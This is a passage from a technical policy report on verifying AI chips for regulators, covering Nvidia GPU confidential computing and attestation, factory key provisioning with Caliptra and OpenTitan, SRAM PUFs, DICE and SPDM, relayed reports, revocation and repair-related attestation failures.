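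Programs are supposed to run only after attestation succeeds. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, this rule depends on a ready-state that the driver sets to record whether attestation has passed. The driver runs in the tenant's virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues describe marking the GPU as ready as the user's choice. The rule is therefore less useful to a regulator when the tenant and the operator are the same company, as at many AI developers, because that company decides whether its own programs can run.

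Attestation is harder to classify because it began as part of confidential computing, but by June 2026 Nertney and Gilson were describing its extension to other modes and device types, including Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software and reports that bypass the server's main operating system. An assessor should ask for a report from a GPU in the configuration the operator uses, since a successful demonstration in CC-On may be weak evidence about the same GPU in CC-Off.

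Requiring CC-On would also make monitoring harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables performance counters in this mode because someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Some regulators would like to know this, for instance to tell whether a cluster is training a model or serving one. If CC-On were compulsory, regulators couldn't use the counters either and would need evidence from another source, such as the software running inside the protected virtual machine.

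The mode also extends to the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China under US export controls. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* give minimum firmware versions for both.

### An outside examination of the H100

Much of what is publicly known about the internals of confidential computing mode comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. Their server had two AMD processors and eight H100s, but it did not support confidential computing across several GPUs, so they assigned one GPU at a time to a protected virtual machine. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and then compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents.

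One experiment measured how much the firewall hides. Software on the server can reach the GPU's control registers through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. The researchers read the whole window 4 bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential computing off and then with it on.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
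| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields returning a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, so the firewall clearly has an effect. Nvidia says these 1,042 remain readable because operators still need a few registers to manage the GPU. But Nvidia does not publish what most registers do, and the researchers could not tell whether any of the 1,042 was dangerous, so they asked Nvidia to explain them. The zeros are also ambiguous, since a zero can mean either that a register is hidden or that nothing exists at that address. The scan only read the registers and did not test which ones the server could still change, which matters more for a guarantee about how the GPU behaves.

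The team also examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route that carries management commands, the GPU and driver encrypt the contents but leave the surrounding information readable, including markers that track which command comes next. Someone in control of the server could watch the pattern of commands and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the surrounding information.

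Gu and colleagues could not examine the route that carries users' own programs in the same way, because the software that handles it is closed. They also could not determine which processor turns on confidential computing mode and produces the attestation report. A 2023 Nvidia talk described the FSP as doing both jobs, while the company's patents describe SEC2 as doing them. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That is fair for a tenant who already trusts Nvidia, but a regulator who wants an independent review of the code that signs the reports has to know where that code runs, and would probably need Nvidia's cooperation or a legal power to demand the documents.

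### What confidential computing costs in 2026

The slowdown matters because it gives honest operators a reason to leave the mode off, and dishonest ones a small extra reason to fake it. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured it on a server with eight B200 GPUs, comparing runs with the protections on and off. In a well-configured system, the protections reduced throughput by about 1–3% when running a finished model. NVIDIA reported in July 2026 that performance in this mode reached up to 98% of normal.

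Less careful setups did much worse. On one GPU running an 8-billion-parameter model with standard serving software, throughput fell by 34–39%. The GPU calculated as fast as before, but the software had to stop at every step and wait for encrypted results to come back. On a different model, patched software removed nearly all the slowdown.

The researchers traced the slowdown to two sources. The first is a delay of about 12 microseconds each time the server sends work to the GPU. In one test the server did this about 185 times per step, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Grouping the work into fewer, larger batches avoids most of that delay. The second source is NVLink encryption, which cut the bandwidth between GPUs by roughly 10–18% and raised the typical delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. No software patch removes this second slowdown,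 but an operator can reduce it by splitting a model across the GPUs in a way that needs less communication.

Training involves a lot of communication between GPUs, and the mode reduced training throughput by 10–13% on the same server. Asad and Grunseid did not test training across several servers. If the figure held for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, turning on the mode would be like losing 1,000 to 1,300 of them. A regulator could therefore require the mode for serving models without much economic harm, but requiring it for large training runs would meet more resistance. Asad and Grunseid assumed the mode was secure and measured only its effect on performance.

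### The inventory

In the table, "always on" means the feature works even if the operator never enables confidential computing. The control column lists who can turn the feature on or off, or decide what it accepts.

| Feature | Present | Always on | Publicly documented | Controlled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP boot ROM | Hopper and Blackwell | Yes | Its role, but not its code | Nvidia, at manufacture |
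| Signature checks on firmware | Hopper and Blackwell | Yes | The sequence, but not the firmware's source code | Nvidia signs; the operator supplies the files |
| Identity key in fuses | Hopper and Blackwell | Yes | Its purpose and certificates | Nvidia, at manufacture |
| Board-level root of trust | Some boards | Yes, where fitted | Partly | Whoever specifies the board |
| Signed attestation report | Hopper and Blackwell | Unclear; began with confidential computing | Largely, but not the code that signs it | The GPU signs; the operator can block delivery |
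| Confidential computing setting | Hopper and Blackwell, with a suitable server processor | The setting is always there; the default is off | Yes | Operator |
| Firewall around registers and memory | Hopper and Blackwell | No | Its purpose, but not most of the exposed registers | Operator, through the setting |
| Encrypted traffic between processor and GPU | Hopper and Blackwell | No | Mostly | Operator, through the setting |
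| Encrypted NVLink | Blackwell | No | Its existence and cost | Operator, through the setting |
| Direct device access with TDISP and IDE | Blackwell hardware; software support incomplete | No | The standards are public | Operator, with a compatible processor and driver |
| Ready-state that holds back programs | Hopper and Blackwell | No | Yes | The tenant's driver |

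## Giving each chip an identity key at manufacture

A verifier that accepts an attestation report assumes that only one chip could have signed it. This depends on what happened at the factory when the chip received its unique device secret, the random value from which its identity keys are derived. Anyone with a copy of the secret can sign reports as that chip from any computer, and the verifier can't tell from the signature that the chip didn't produce it.

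A chip can get its secret in three ways. A secure machine in the factory can generate the secret and send it to the chip, the chip can generate its own and burn it into eFuses, or the chip can derive it at every startup from tiny irregularities in its circuits.

### Secrets stored in fuses

OpenTitan, an open design for root-of-trust chips, supports both factory injection and self-generation. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes injection from a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened computer that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. The chip makes a temporary key pair and sends out the public key, the chip's ID number and an authentication code. A server attached to the HSM checks the code, generates the chip's secrets and encrypts them so that only this chip can decrypt them. The factory's test machine passes on the encrypted secrets but cannot decrypt them. However,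 because the server generates the secrets, anyone who controls it could keep a copy of every one.

When a chip generates its own key, it exports only the public key, and the server signs the certificate. Nobody outside the chip has to see the private key. The danger is a bad random number generator, which the factory can't easily catch because it isn't supposed to look at the output. Self-generation still seems clearly better for a regulator who worries about someone holding a database of private keys. It probably saves little money, since the factory needs a secure server either way.

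Both methods store the secret in eFuses, which are durable but leave little room for error. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* warns that writing the same location twice can make the chip useless, and that a reset during programming can corrupt the stored value. If an aging or overheated chip misread a fuse, the secret would change and the chip's reports would no longer match its certificate. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells chipmakers to protect the fuses with spare copies or error correction for the life of the chip.

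Fuses keep their contents when the power is off, so a laboratory that has opened the chip's package can take as long as it likes to read them. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the package.

### Secrets from manufacturing variation

A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the secret. The most common kind uses SRAM, the fast memory found in almost every chip. An SRAM cell has two small opposing circuits. When the power comes on, the slightly stronger one determines whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip, even among chips of the same design.

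Some cells are so evenly balanced that they start differently from one day to the next. In *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) switched 16 small circuit boards on and off about 11 million times each over two years. At the beginning, an average of 2.49% of the bits differed from a board's first reading. After two years, the average was 2.97%, and the worst board reached 3.25%. Cells get noisier with age because holding a value wears down the stronger side, which brings the two sides closer to balance.

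Error correction deals with the noise. In the example below, the chip uses five memory cells to protect one bit of a key. At the factory, it compares the cells' start-up values with five copies of the key bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. It stores the result, called helper data, in ordinary memory.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up values at the factory | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
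| Key bit, five copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Helper data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Later start-up values, with cell 3 wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Later values compared with helper data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row has four 1s and one 0, so the chip takes the majority and recovers the key bit, 1. It would get the bit wrong only if three or more cells flipped. If each cell has a 3% chance of flipping, independently of the others, a 256-bit key read without correction would be correct only about once in 2,400 starts. Using five cells per key bit cuts the failure rate to about 6%, which is still far too high. Fifteen cells per bit reduce it to about one start in a million, but require 3,840 cells.

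Helper data can leak part of the key. On the boards that Wang and colleagues tested, 62.7% of cells started as a 1, rather than 50%. An attacker who knew this and read the helper data in the example could guess the key bit correctly 62.7% of the time, and more often if the bit were repeated over more cells. Real designs therefore also have to correct for this bias.

Wang and colleagues put the limit of error correction at about 25% wrong bits, so a 3% error rate is well within it. But they worked for a company that sells PUFs, and they tested simple 5-volt microcontrollers at room temperature, whereas a data-center GPU runs hot for years. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes a cheaper design that selects the most stable cells and then corrects a single error. Its error rate rose from 1% at 25°C to 1.33% at 40–80°C, and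 to 1.67% after five hours of continuous use. With the loosest selection rule tested, there were two wrong bits after those five hours, one more than the design can correct, so a maker of AI chips would want a much larger margin.

Nobody in the factory has to see the secret of a physically unclonable function (PUF), and the secret is absent from the chip when the power is off. A laboratory would have to attack a running chip, which is probably harder than reading fuses but still possible, because the secret has to reappear at every start. A PUF also needs extra memory cells and error-correction circuits. Wang and colleagues argue that storing keys in one-time memory won't scale to billions of cheap connected devices. That argument has little force for AI accelerators, which are expensive enough to justify handling each one carefully.

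### Caliptra's sequence from wafer to locked fuses

Caliptra makes a good worked example because its designers publish the factory steps, although Nvidia's factories may do things differently. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out roughly this order:

1. **Wafer test.** Every chip begins with all its fuses at zero and almost everything locked. A test machine unlocks it, checks that the circuits work, and burns in the tokens that control later changes of life-cycle state.
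2. **Seed.** The test machine burns in hashes of the keys that may sign firmware, followed by a 64-byte random seed. The seed comes either from the chip's own random number generator or from an outside source such as an HSM.
3. **Certificate request.** Caliptra turns the seed into the unique device secret, derives an identity key pair and produces a request containing the public key. It adds an authentication code to show that the request came from a real Caliptra.
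4. **Endorsement.** The test machine forwards the request to an HSM, which checks the code and signs the chip's identity certificate.
5. **Locking.** The fuses are in groups, and writing a hash of a group's contents into the group blocks further changes to it. The test machine then moves the chip into its production state.

The lock prevents anyone from burning the seed's remaining 0 bits to 1 after the factory has programmed it. Without the lock, somebody could burn every bit of the seed to 1 in two chips, and both would then have the same secret.

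The 64 bytes in the fuses are an encrypted seed. Each time the chip powers up, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the seed with a second key, derives the identity key from it and immediately erases the decrypted seed. Firmware can have the hardware sign something but cannot read the identity key, as Caliptra's developers explained at Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference. The CHIPS Alliance obscures the seed this way so that a factory worker who copies it, or an attacker who intercepts it on its way from the fuses, still lacks the key needed to decrypt it.

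How much this helps depends on where the second key comes from. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification*, chipmakers either get it from a PUF or fix it in the circuit design before manufacturing. If they fix it in the design, every chip of that version has the same key, and each company decides whether to change it between versions. A laboratory that extracts the key from one chip then needs only the fuse contents of any other chip that shares it, so each further chip costs less to attack. With a PUF, the attacker has to repeat the whole attack on every chip, so the best arrangement for a regulator may be a PUF that protects the fuses rather than one that replaces them.

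The foundry also receives the circuit design, including any key fixed in it. If the foundry colluded with whoever injects the seeds, the two could compute every chip's secret. OpenTitan's security model similarly assumes that the foundry does not collude with the packaging house. Caliptra can avoid this risk by generating the seed on the chip.

The HSM signs two certificates per chip, one with a 96-byte elliptic-curve signature and the other with a 4,627-byte signature from ML-DSA-87, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The smaller signature fits in 768 fuses, but the larger would need 37,016, so makers will probably store the larger one in flash memory or on a server. Erasing that copy doesn't let an operator forge anything, and the maker can supply another.

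### Where a regulator could watch

In a typical supply chain, a foundry makes the wafers, a packaging house cuts them into chips and encloses each one, and a board maker mounts the chips on boards. The chipmaker's certificate authority signs the identity certificates, sometimes through equipment at another company's plant. Caliptra's guide assumes for simplicity that everything happens at the final test after packaging, but lets the chipmaker choose the stage.

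| Stage | What happens to the identity | What a regulator could witness or register |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafer test; some designs add an ID number here | The number of working chips on each wafer, and any ID numbers |
| Packaging house | The chip gets its secret and requests a certificate; the test machine locks the fuses | The source of the secret, each chip's public key, and the destruction of rejects |
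| Maker's certificate authority | An HSM signs the request | A copy of every certificate, and a count to compare with the factory's |
| Board maker | The chip joins a board with its own serial number | Which chip is on which board |
| Delivery | The identity stays the same | The buyer, the location and a test report signed by the chip |

Final test is probably the best stage at which to register a chip, because its public key already exists and the chip has not yet left the factory. The foundry's records are useful for cross-checking registrations. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes a scheme in which a chip's ID number can include its wafer lot and its position on the wafer. An inspector could then ask what happened to the chip from a particular position.

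It also matters who signs the certificates. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* (Trippel, Munjal and colleagues) distinguishes three business arrangements. A chipmaker selling on the open market burns in the secrets and signs the certificates itself. If it builds chips for one customer, that customer can sign the certificates when the chips arrive. A cloud company that makes chips for its own use controls the whole process. An operator that signs the certificates could also certify a key that exists only on a laptop, and the certificate would look valid. A regulator would need to collect the public keys at the factory or have an inspector there when the chips generate them.

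### Copied keys, weak keys and missing chips

The CHIPS Alliance warns that factory failures can create identities with no chip behind them or leave chips with no identity of their own. If a factory puts the same seed into 100 chips, all 100 will have the same identity key, and a register will list them as a single chip. An operator could declare one and secretly run the other 99. A physical count would reveal the extra chips, but remote attestation would not.

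Keys shared across a batch, like the firmware-authentication key in Nvidia's V100, are a related danger. Caliptra still uses a shared key for the narrower purpose of authenticating certificate requests. This key is part of the circuit design, so every chip in a project has the same one, and the CHIPS Alliance advises changing it for each new project. A thief with the key and access to the factory network could obtain a genuine certificate for a fake chip. Caliptra 1.0 did not authenticate requests, so network access alone would have been enough.

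Outsiders may also be able to work out a key that the chip never leaks. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, found such a flaw in software that Infineon, a German chipmaker, supplied for its security chips. It built RSA keys from prime numbers with a recognizable pattern, so an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without touching the device. For a 2048-bit key, this took about 141 years of work by a single processor core, or $20,000–40,000 of rented computing. A 1024-bit key cost $40–80. The work is easy to split across machines, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) gives a worst case of 17 days for a 2048-bit key on 1,000 rented machines.

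The flaw had been in security-certified products since at least 2012. Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher. Major vendors released software updates, but these did not repair existing keys. Estonia, which used the chips in its national identity cards, blocked the affected certificates on November 3, 2017, and began issuing new ones, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

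The researchers discovered the flaw by looking for patterns in a large collection of public keys, and they never had to take a chip apart. A regulator with a register of public keys could run similar tests, but they would be less powerful on a design like Caliptra. Caliptra scrambles its seed with hash functions before making a key, so a badly generated seed still gives a public key that looks random. The main visible symptom would be duplicates. If a faulty generator could produce only $2^{32}$ different seeds, a register of $n = 100{,}000$ chips would contain on average

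$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2 \cdot 2^{32}} \approx 1.2$$

matching pairs. With $2^{40}$ possible seeds, there would probably be none, even though an attacker could still try every seed. Someone therefore has to test the random number generator itself before production begins.

A register also doesn't help with chips that are never entered in it. Suppose the foundry counts 10,000 working chips and the certificate authority issues 9,900 certificates. The missing 100 may have broken during packaging, or somebody may have recorded good chips as rejects and sold them. Chips stolen before the factory unlocks them are hard to use, but a chip that has passed final test works whether or not anyone has registered it. An operator with such chips would leave them out of its reports, so the regulator has to notice the gap in the factory's numbers.

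### Revoking one chip or a whole factory

When a single chip's key leaks, the maker adds that chip's certificate to a public revocation list, and verifiers that check the list stop accepting it. Leaks are hard to detect, though, because a forger has every reason to hide them. Revocation is also permanent for the chip. A Caliptra identity certificate lasts until the end of the year 9999, and the factory identity behind it cannot be renewed. An innocent owner would have a chip that still computes normally but can't prove what it is. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* includes an option for the owner to vouch for the chip with an owner-issued certificate, but a regulator has no reason to accept one from an operator it distrusts.

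A leaked issuing key, the key that signs chips' certificates, does far more damage because the thief can create certificates for any number of chips that don't exist. The maker can't identify the forgeries to revoke them individually, so it has to revoke the issuing key's own certificate. Every genuine chip whose certificate was signed with that key then fails attestation too. Makers can limit the damage by using several issuing keys, so that a leak of one doesn't affect chips certified with the others. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) shows a separate issuing authority for each facility that manufactures the security chips in its switch trays, all under one company root.

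The 400,000 chips would not need new secrets, because only the issuing key leaked. The maker could sign their existing public keys again with a new issuing key. Caliptra never uses its own identity certificate, so the replacement can be stored on a server without anyone touching the chip. But the maker must know which public keys belong to real chips, and it can't rely on a list that the thief might have added to. It could instead use a copy that the regulator made at final test, before the leak. If verifiers also accepted only keys on that list, forged certificates would fail even before anyone discovered the theft.

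## Checking identity and firmware remotely with DICE and SPDM

A register of public keys lets a verifier tell which chip signed a report, but a genuine chip can still run altered firmware. If the chip had only one signing key, altered firmware with access to it could sign the hash of the original version and pass the check. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) gives the chip a different key for every version of its firmware, so the altered version never gets the original version's key. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) carries certificates and reports to the verifier.

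### Turning firmware into a key

When a chip powers on, only its boot ROM can use the unique device secret, $S_0$. The boot ROM hashes the first mutable code, $c_1$, mixes the hash with the device secret to make a new secret, and generates a key pair from the result:

$$S_1 = \mathrm{KDF}(S_0, H(c_1)), \qquad (sk_1, pk_1) = \mathrm{KeyPair}(S_1)$$

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way function that turns a secret and some other input into a new secret. Using a key made from $S_0$, the boot ROM signs a certificate that contains $pk_1$ and describes the code. It then locks $S_0$ until the next reset and passes $S_1$ to the first mutable code, which does the same for the stage after it:

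$$S_{n+1} = \mathrm{KDF}(S_n, H(c_{n+1}))$$

Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, which fills in details that the DICE standard leaves open, requires each stage to destroy or lock its own secret before the next stage starts.

The toy example below uses firmware that is six bits long. Its hash is the remainder when its square is divided by 97. The new secret is the device secret times the hash, and the public key is 5 raised to the new secret, again keeping only the remainder in each case.

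| | Original firmware | One bit changed | Original firmware, another chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device secret | 31 | 31 | 33 |
| Firmware | 101100 (44) | 101101 (45) | 101100 (44) |
| Hash | 93 | 85 | 93 |
| New secret | 70 | 16 | 62 |
| Public key | 3 | 36 | 49 |

The changed firmware receives the secret 16 and can sign only with the key derived from that secret. To sign as the original, it would need the secret 70, which depends on a device secret that the boot ROM has already locked. Anyone could guess numbers this small by trying every possibility, but Google's profile uses 256-bit secrets.

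DICE doesn't stop altered firmware from running. It still gives that firmware a working key with a valid certificate, but the certificate shows that the firmware was altered. In Google's DICE profile, the key also depends on the chip's configuration, the keys allowed to sign its firmware, and its mode (such as normal, debug or recovery), so switching to debug mode changes the key even if the code stays the same.

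As in secure boot, a flaw in one stage exposes the later ones. If an attacker steals $S_1$ from a buggy version of the first mutable code, they can compute the key of any firmware that could run on top of that version, even firmware with no flaws. A repaired version has a different $S_1$, which the attacker doesn't know. But the stolen $S_1$ still works, so verifiers also have to stop accepting the buggy version's hash. A firmware update can't fix a leak of $S_0$.

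### Caliptra's four identities

Caliptra applies this method in layers. Each identity in the table includes everything above it.

| Identity | What it adds | When it changes | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent (IDevID) | The unique device secret | Never | The maker |
| Owner-renewable (LDevID) | Random values that the owner can burn into fuses | When the owner burns in new values | The permanent identity |
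| First firmware-bound (AliasFMC) | A hash of Caliptra's first mutable code, the owner's firmware key and the chip's security state | When any of these changes | The owner-renewable identity |
| Second firmware-bound (AliasRT) | A hash of Caliptra's main firmware | When that firmware changes | The first firmware-bound identity |

A regulator should use the permanent identity to tell which chip it is dealing with. That identity is the only one of the four that the operator can't change, and the regulator can record its public key before the chip leaves the factory.

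The owner-renewable identity is meant partly to help resale, because the CHIPS Alliance doesn't want new owners to be burdened with the previous owner's identity. That is reasonable between two companies, but a regulator who tracks chips wants the identity to survive a sale, especially an unreported one. Renewal may not help resale much, because the fuses have room for only 32 bytes of new random values and the CHIPS Alliance doesn't generally expect second-hand buyers to have any space left.

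A verifier who sees the whole certificate chain can still identify a chip after its renewable key is replaced, because the permanent key signs the certificate for each new one. But Caliptra also lets an owner's certificate authority directly certify the renewable key or the first firmware-bound key, and the resulting chain could leave out the permanent identity. A regulator should reject chains that omit it.

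The renewable identity is still worth recording, because a thief with only the device secret can't reproduce it once an honest owner has burned in new values. If a chip reports a different renewable key, either its owner has renewed it or someone is forging reports, and the regulator should ask which.

For claims about firmware, the report needs a signature from a firmware-bound key whose certificate chain leads back to the permanent key. A regulator shouldn't register the firmware-bound keys, because every routine update would make the register out of date. These keys also cover only Caliptra's own firmware. The rest of the chip's firmware appears in recorded measurements or in further keys derived from those measurements.

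### An SPDM exchange, message by message

The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), from the industry standards body DMTF, defines how a requester sends queries to a responder, usually the device, and how the responder replies. The protocol became an international standard in February 2026 as part of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

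| The requester asks for | The device returns | What this proves |
|---|---|---|
| Version, capabilities and algorithms | The features and cryptographic methods it supports | Nothing yet, because the reply is unsigned |
| Certificates | Its certificate chain | The maker certified this public key, but anyone could have copied the chain |
| An answer to a challenge containing a 32-byte random number | A signature over the number and the earlier messages | Whoever holds the private key is answering now, and nobody altered the earlier messages |
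| Measurements, with a new random number | Hashes or settings, with a signature if requested | If signed, the holder of the key is reporting these values now |
| Key exchange, then a finish message | A temporary public key, a signature and a confirmation | The requester shares secret session keys with the holder of the device's key |

The challenge makes the first two rows useful. If an attacker on the connection changed the list of algorithms to force a weaker one, the device and the requester would have different records of the conversation, and the signature check would fail. On a chip that uses DICE, the signing key can be bound to the firmware, so a valid signature also ties the reply to a particular firmware version.

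*A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) explains that a request for measurements clears the stored messages that the challenge would have covered. DMTF therefore recommends at least one successful challenge before any request for measurements.

A signature on the measurements is optional. Without one, any software that relays the measurements could change them, so a regulator should always ask for a signature. The signature doesn't show when the device took the measurements. Some devices can't take new measurements without a reset, so a signature made today may cover a hash recorded at start-up months ago.

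Key exchange protects the data sent afterwards. Gu and colleagues count 44 separate keys that the driver and an H100 derive from one SPDM session in confidential computing mode to protect different kinds of traffic. A session can also reveal some firmware changes, because by default the device must end the session when an update that changes its measurements takes effect. The requester can instead let the device decide whether to end it.

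Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, used software that checks protocols mathematically to find a way to break authentication in SPDM 1.2. The newest version of the standard and the reference code adopted their fix, but device makers still have to ship it, so an assessor should ask which revision a product uses. Some products also lack parts of the protocol. The SPDM 1.1 commands that NVIDIA (2025) lists for its networking devices include challenges and measurements but no key exchange.

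### Following one Nvidia GPU check

The check that Gu and colleagues traced on the H100 goes like this:

1. **Certificates.** The GPU supplies certificates for its attestation key, which signs reports, and its permanent device identity key. The driver supplies the three above them, called the provisioner, model and root certificates.
2. **Revocation.** The verifier swaps in its own copy of the root and checks the signatures in the chain. It also asks Nvidia's online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
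3. **Report.** The verifier sends a random number, and the GPU returns its measurement records with a signature from the attestation key. As in DICE, the GPU made this key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware.
4. **Reference values.** The report identifies the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads Nvidia's file of reference values for each, then checks the files' signatures and certificates.
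5. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurements with the values that the files allow. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The software also reports the result of each step. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for the random number, the certificates, the measurements and whether the GPU's debug facilities are on. One result shows whether the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the one in the report. Another gives a warning if Nvidia has put a certificate on hold. A tenant may need only the overall pass or fail, but a regulator should read the separate results because its rule may be stricter than Nvidia's.

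Gu and colleagues describe a verifier that runs inside the tenant's protected virtual machine. A regulator can't rely on a "passed" result from software that the operator controls, so it has to choose the random number itself, then either check the signed report or send it to a verification service it trusts.

### The many reports of a GB200 system

A report from one GPU covers very little of a modern AI system. The five board-level roots of trust in the GB200 switch tray respond over SPDM, and a trusted platform module (TPM), which measures the bootloaders, reports separately.

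The tray's management controller collects the five SPDM reports, and in NVIDIA's description an outside verifier deals only with this controller. The TPM's report isn't available from the controller, so the verifier has to get it through the tray's operating system. Both routes require a login, which the operator would have to provide.

The management controller can't forge a report because it doesn't have the signing keys, but it can withhold one. If someone requests a report through the tray's operating system without supplying a random number, the controller generates the number itself. A regulator who receives such a report can't tell whether it is new or whether the operator saved it earlier, when everything was in order.

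A full rack has many more components to check. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a rack of the newer GB300 generation has 18 compute trays with two Grace processors each. Together with the rack's 72 GPUs, that makes 108 large chips, not counting the switch trays and network cards. Even if every component passes, the verifier has many separately signed reports and, as Nertney and Gilson acknowledge, no established way to prove that they all came from one system.

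### Genuine reports from somewhere else

An operator can exploit that gap by relaying a report. Suppose a regulator sends a random number to a data center in one country. The operator forwards it to a compliant GPU in another country, which signs it and sends the report back. Every check in the previous sections passes. The random number proves that the report is new, but not where the GPU is. Rezabek (2026) points out the same gap in processors, whose reports certify the model, microcode and starting state but give no evidence of physical location.

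The TEE.fail researchers could use another computer's GPU report because Nvidia's GPU reports are not tied to the virtual machine the GPU is supposed to protect, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

A relay doesn't undermine a simple inventory, because the response still comes from the registered chip. It also can't make one chip look like two, because each chip has its own key. Two operators could both report the same chip, but a regulator who compares all the reports would see the same identity twice.

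One possible fix for claims about a chip's location or current job is to tie the chip's report to one from a TPM on the same server, so that a borrowed report no longer matches. This works well for a tenant who trusts the cloud company to say which TPMs are in its buildings, but it is much weaker for a regulator, because the cloud company is the party the regulator is trying to check.

### Depending on the maker's answers

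NVIDIA issues the GPU's certificates, publishes the reference values and answers the revocation queries. It also offers a remote service that performs the whole check. The reference values and revocation replies are fairly well protected against the operator. The reference files are signed, and each revocation query contains a random number, so an operator can't replay an old reply that says a certificate is still good.

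A regulator who relies on these checks still has to trust Nvidia. If Nvidia lists a bad firmware version as correct, by mistake or under government pressure, every verifier that relies on its list will accept that version. If Nvidia doesn't revoke a stolen key, verifiers will keep accepting reports forged with it. An outage at the revocation service could also make thousands of uncompromised chips impossible to check.

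A regulator can reduce this dependence. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its networking products, describes the company as the source of both endorsements and reference values but says that others can build their own verifiers. Intel (2026) already runs a service that checks a protected virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs in one procedure. Such a service still relies on Nvidia to say which chips are genuine. The regulator could add its own register of keys from the factory, a dated archive of reference values, and a list of firmware versions it rejects.

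A regulator probably couldn't install its own certificates on every component, though. SPDM gives a device up to eight slots for certificate chains, so the standard would allow one for a regulator. But NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else on its board-level roots of trust (NVIDIA, 2026). For those components, the regulator's endorsement would have to be stored in an outside database.

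### When a chip does not answer

SPDM gives a verifier no way to tell why a device isn't responding. The device could be broken, on its way to a repair center, behind a failed network switch, or running work that the operator wants to hide.

Treating every missing report as a violation would penalize operators for many ordinary breakdowns, but a tolerant rule would let them hide working chips. Suppose a regulator allows 2% of a 10,000-chip fleet to be silent at any time. If only 50 chips are out of service, the operator can use another 150 without reporting on them. A better rule would probably give each silent chip a deadline, after which the operator must either get a report from it or show it to an inspector. The inspector can confirm that a dead chip isn't training anything, although a chip that can't sign can't prove its identity.

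### Repairs that look like tampering

A chip that nobody has tampered with can also fail the check. The clearest example involves HBM3, the fast memory inside the package of many Hopper GPUs. To avoid replacing whole GPUs because of a fault in one part of the memory, Nvidia added a repair that permanently switches off the faulty channel. The repair programs fuses during the diagnostics run before a customer returns a GPU. The GPU then works normally, but some measurements in its attestation report have changed.

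Older drivers did not recognize the change as legitimate, so repaired GPUs failed attestation with a message about mismatched measurements. The mistake was in what the software expected, so the hardware needed no further change. NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and recommends version 550.127.05 or later. It says the failures are not a security vulnerability and suggests that customers show its advisory to their security teams.

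Some other failures are also harmless. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that GPU attestation may report a mismatch in measurement record 9. Fully stopping and restarting the virtual machine fixes this, but restarting from inside it does not. Google and Nvidia were working on a permanent fix when Google published the warning.

These failures can outnumber the ones caused by tampering. If 100 GPUs in a fleet of 10,000 have had the memory repair and the operator has tampered with 10 others, only 1 failure in 11 is evidence of cheating. An inspector who investigates the first few failures and finds only repairs may stop taking the rest seriously. A dishonest operator could also blame a repair for any mismatch.

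The regulator should therefore ask which measurements failed and test the explanation. A GPU that failed because of the memory repair should pass once the operator installs a newer driver, and the regulator should investigate any GPU that still fails. Verifiers should not be told to ignore the troublesome measurements, even though that would be simpler, because an operator could then learn which ones nobody is checking.

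## Judging a boot ROM that cannot be repaired

Signature checks, measurements and identity keys all depend on the boot ROM, but manufacturers deliberately make its code unchangeable, so they can't correct a mistake in it.

### Why makers fix the first code permanently

MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogs common design weaknesses, counts a rewritable root of trust as a weakness. Examples are start-up code stored in flash memory and ROM code that trusts a key whose hash is stored in flash. But MITRE's *CWE-1310* also lists a ROM that the maker can't patch as a weakness, because a flaw found after sale leaves the chip permanently vulnerable.

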